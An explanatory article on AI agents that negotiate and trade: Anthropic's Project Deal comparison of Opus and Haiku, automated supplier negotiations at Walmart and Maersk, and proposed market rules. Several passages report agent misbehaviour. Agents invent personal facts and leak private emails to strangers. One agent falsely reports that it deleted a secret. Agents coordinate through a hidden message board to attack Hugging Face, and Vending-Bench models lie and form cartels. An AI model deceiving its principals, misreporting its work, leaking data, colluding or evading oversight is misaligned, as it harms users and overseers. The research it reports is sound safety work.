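Each employee started with $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's system prompt. One employee requested and received an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

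The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging software. They took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they wrote in ordinary sentences with no set bargaining procedure. They never consulted their owners before agreeing to a deal, and Anthropic stresses that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The deals totaled just over $4,000, about $22 each, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

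### The same goods, sold by two models

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same employees and goods. In two of them, including the real one, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had completed a survey.

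These are the main differences between the models. The intervals follow approximately from the p-values that Anthropic reports.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher |
| Selling price, 44 items sold once by each model | $3.64 higher | $0.90 to $6.40 higher |
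| Selling price, all four markets | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 higher |
| Price paid as buyer, all four markets | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 lower |

The average item sold for about $20, so the last two differences are 12% to 13% of that. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus also got $65 for a lab-grown ruby by asking $60 and letting several interested buyers bid it up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

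Random assignment makes it unlikely that Opus did better because it represented people with better things to sell. But the price figures cover only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found more promising trading partners. If so, the figures overstate its skill at haggling, although sellers still got the extra money.

In another of Anthropic's comparisons, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. Much of that $5.55 gap probably reflects different goods rather than the buyer's model, because it is more than twice the model's estimated effect on the price of the same item.

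More deals aren't necessarily better for the owner. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and this still counts as a deal.

### Did the people with the weaker agent notice?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. But if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, an agent that did badly in both roles could also average 4. Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

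Anthropic also showed people what their agent had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The survey is consistent with that but too small to establish it. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus, so a moderate preference could have gone undetected. Even so, these people had more information than most customers would. Someone who uses an agent in an ordinary market sees one outcome and never learns what a different agent would have got for the same item.

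People's instructions to their agents affected results less than the choice of model did. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the advantage fell to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining saved nothing. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because people chose their own instructions. Anthropic also notes that the finding is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that prompting strategies affect an agent's results. Entrants' prompts also clearly mattered in MIT's tournament.

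Some agents made things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The outing went ahead and nobody lost anything, but an agent could also invent a service history for a used car.

The participants were volunteers at the company that makes the models, trading with colleagues for small sums. One told the interviewer that he wanted his co-workers to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Both models came from that company, so the results don't show how a Claude agent would do against another developer's. Everyone had Opus in the real market, so nobody lost money by having Haiku, and the price gaps come from simulated sales of real goods. These gaps are consistent with the laboratory evidence on capability gaps. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for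 such an agent.

### Companies that bargain by chatbot

Large companies have automated some supplier negotiations for years, though the best-documented systems work differently from the agents in Project Deal. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about a fifth of them sign standard terms that often go unnegotiated, because hiring enough buyers to bargain with them would cost more than it gained. Walmart automated these negotiations with a chatbot from Pactum, a negotiation software company.

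The first trial, at Walmart Canada, lasted three months and covered equipment and services that Walmart doesn't resell, such as shopping carts. *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (Talking Logistics, 2023) reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average.

The chatbot has little freedom. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that a company's staff decide beforehand which trades are acceptable, such as paying a supplier earlier in return for a discount. The software then presents the options to a person at the supplier, who can make a counter-offer. The tools are deterministic, so they can't produce an unexpected offer as a language model might. Walmart's experience therefore shows that suppliers will bargain with a machine, but it gives little evidence of whether a language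 model can work out what suppliers want.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, uses a chatbot mainly to arrange inland transport. Martin Rand of Pactum says in FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations* that the software contacts local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship arrives and offers them guaranteed volume. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk, while at Walmart, AI negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval.

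Revilla and Saenz describe Vodafone's system as semi-autonomous. They say it negotiated maintenance and operations contracts and achieved "significant savings", but they give no figure. In Efficio's *AI in procurement*, Ninian Wilson, who runs Vodafone's procurement company, describes a different use, in which an autonomous sourcing system coaches suppliers during a tender, for instance by telling them that their bid is weak on health and safety. He adds that suppliers already use AI to write their responses, so some of these exchanges are becoming AI-to-AI communication.

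Published results vary a good deal. They include a figure from Pactum that appeared in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.

| Company | Result | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Canada | 1.5% saved | First chatbot trial | Article co-written by a Walmart executive |
| Walmart | 3% saved | Contract talks with 2,000 suppliers at once | Pactum |
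| Walmart | 7% to 10% saved | Later chatbot negotiations | MIT Sloan Management Review, from the companies' accounts |
| Maersk | 7% to 8% saved | Automated negotiations of several kinds | MIT Sloan Management Review, from the companies' accounts |
| Vodafone | Tenders about 30% faster | A forecast | Vodafone's head of procurement |

No source describes a trial that randomly assigned suppliers to a human negotiator or the chatbot. Many of Walmart's suppliers had never negotiated their terms before, so its savings may come more from negotiating at all than from the chatbot's skill. Maersk's figure also covers online auctions, where competition between suppliers lowers prices even without skilled bargaining.

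The figures aren't very independent either. Mary Lacity and Remko van Hoek, who wrote the 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review study, also wrote the earlier Walmart article with Michael DeWitt, a vice president at Walmart. Pulley (2022) reported in *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?* that Maersk's investment arm had put money into Pactum. Everyone who measured the savings had some stake in the project or relied on someone who did, though that doesn't make the savings false.

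Suppliers seem content. In follow-up surveys, 83% liked being able to make a counter-offer, and Fox Business reports that about three quarters preferred the chatbot to a person. However, *Pactum's AI contract negotiations*, a teaching case from Thunderbird School of Global Management, mentions difficulties in maintaining relationships with suppliers. Project Deal also suggests that satisfaction is not reliable evidence of a good deal, and no published figure shows how much suppliers gained or lost.

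A buyer can report a gain from longer payment terms even when the two companies together are worse off. Pactum's *Capture savings* lists longer payment terms among the goals a buyer can set. Suppose a supplier has to wait 15 days longer for $100,000 and borrows at 12% a year in the meantime, while the buyer would otherwise have borrowed at 5%. The delay costs the supplier about $493 and saves the buyer about $205, a combined loss of about $288. Paying early in exchange for a discount can leave both with more.

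### Agents among strangers who want to trick them

Truckers who answer Maersk's chatbot want a contract, but an agent with its own email address will also hear from people who mean harm. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of live agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to memory, messaging and computer tools. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too.

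The agents did most of what strangers asked, unless the request looked openly suspicious. When a stranger claimed to be in a hurry, one agent gave him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but handed over the whole email that contained it. A third gave away its owner's private email address before it became suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with the owner.

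For a bargaining agent, this kind of failure could be worse than poor haggling. If a buyer's budget is in an email, a seller who gets the agent to forward the email learns the budget without having to infer it from offers. The agents protected information labelled as sensitive better than unlabelled information that was harmful to share, and a price limit is usually the second kind.

The agents also sometimes gave their owners incorrect reports. A researcher asked one agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still on the provider's server. So a principal who asks an agent what it has disclosed will sometimes get an incorrect answer, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

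Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They made the failures easier to find by giving the agents unrestricted access to their machines and ignoring OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. That advice is hard to follow in a market, though, because agents there are meant to deal with strangers.

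### When the agents act together

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) reviews three cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In one, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In another, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the third, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different copies of Claude.

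Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. In the espionage case, each copy of Claude was given a task that looked acceptable, so checking the copies one at a time did not reveal the campaign. A marketplace could miss price collusion for the same reason if it tested each agent only on its own before admitting it.

It is less clear how much the agents influenced each other. One OpenAI agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it. But as Anderson points out, an agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson also suggests that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals, since an agent with a large goal needs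 more help, but he calls the evidence mixed. The OpenAI agents' only goal was to do well on their evaluation.

He also worries that copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way at the same time. In a market, a seller who found a message that made one buyer's agent give in could use it on every buyer whose agent runs the same model. None of the three incidents involved trading, so they didn't test this, but the risk grows with the number of people who rely on one model.

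OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents made them more willing to defer to their peers, and an agent that defers to whoever writes to it is a poor negotiator. Anthropic, meanwhile, traced the lies and cartels of some Claude models in Vending-Bench partly to training meant to make them resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared from the benchmark when Anthropic left that training and some business training out of Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 also fell for scam suppliers and still formed some cartels in Andon Labs' other simulations.

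### Rules for markets where agents trade

One proposed remedy is to tell people when they are dealing with an agent. The UK's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recommended this in March 2026. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) also makes a business responsible for anything illegal its agent does. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the business is as responsible for the agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA expects businesses to train, test and monitor their agents, and to fix problems promptly.

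The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the consumer law behind it is. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's global annual turnover. A seller could therefore face a large fine if its agent invented a rival buyer to hurry a customer.

When it published Project Deal six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That claim is too broad for businesses that sell to consumers through an agent, at least in the UK. It is more accurate for Project Deal itself, where both sides were private individuals and the weaker agent's owner lost out without anyone breaking a rule. Negotiations between companies also fall outside the CMA's guidance, but Revilla and Saenz recommend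 that companies tell suppliers that they use AI, how it works and what it does with the supplier's data.

None of these sources tests whether disclosure helps. Disclosing that agents were trading wouldn't have closed the gap in Project Deal, because everyone there already knew. Haiku's users would have needed to know how their agent compared with the others. Disclosure may also disadvantage the agent's principal. In the Diplomacy games where people knew that a program was playing, they lied to CICERO more often than to each other.

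Researchers have done more testing of setups that separate binding offers from talk, as Bergemann and colleagues' simulator does, but they have mostly used the separation for their own convenience. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests a version meant for real systems and built on Agent2Agent, a standard that Google introduced in 2025 for messages between agents from different companies. The standard specifies how agents find and contact each other, but not what counts as a valid offer.

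The paper adds fixed forms for offers, acceptances and refusals, and a program between the two agents that checks each message before passing it on. The program sends back any message that breaks a rule, such as an offer out of turn. If an agent makes an offer worse for itself than its last one, the program delivers the offer but flags it as a possible mistake.

In the test, two agents divided 200 units of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods. Two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, negotiated 30 times under each condition. Efficiency is the pair's total value as a share of the best possible total, averaged over completed deals.

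| Model | Messages | Agreements | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed forms | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed forms, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed forms | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed forms, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

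Both models always reached agreement with fixed forms, but this overstates the improvement because two of Llama 3.1's three failures with free text were agreements that the scoring program had missed. In the paper's standard example, splitting both goods in half would give 75% efficiency, and Llama 3.1 barely beat that with or without the forms. Llama 4 Scout found better trades with the forms. The checks made Llama 3.1's results more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is so small that it could be due to chance.

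Some market rules remove the incentive to offer less than an item is worth to the bidder. In the paper's auction, three agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent that values the item at 90 and faces bids of 65 and 40 pays 65 whether it bids 90 or 75, so it gains nothing by bidding below its true value and risks losing the item. To catch late changes to a bid, the auction has each bidder first send a code computed from its bid and a random number. The bidder then reveals both, and the auctioneer checks that they produce the same code.

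The agent that valued the item most won it in all 60 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once in 30 auctions, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Those errors didn't change the winner because the next-highest value was only 65. If a rival had bid 85, a bid of 75 would have lost an item that the agent should have won. Auction rules can make truthful bidding the best strategy without ensuring that a particular model bids truthfully, so a company that changes the model behind its agent would have to test the agent again.

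These checks enforce the rules of the exchange but don't test whether agents' statements are true, so a seller can falsely claim to have a higher bid in a valid message. The protocol is also unproven for larger groups. When three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, they succeeded once in 24 attempts, and the researchers reached their daily limit on model calls before they could test the versions with and without checks.
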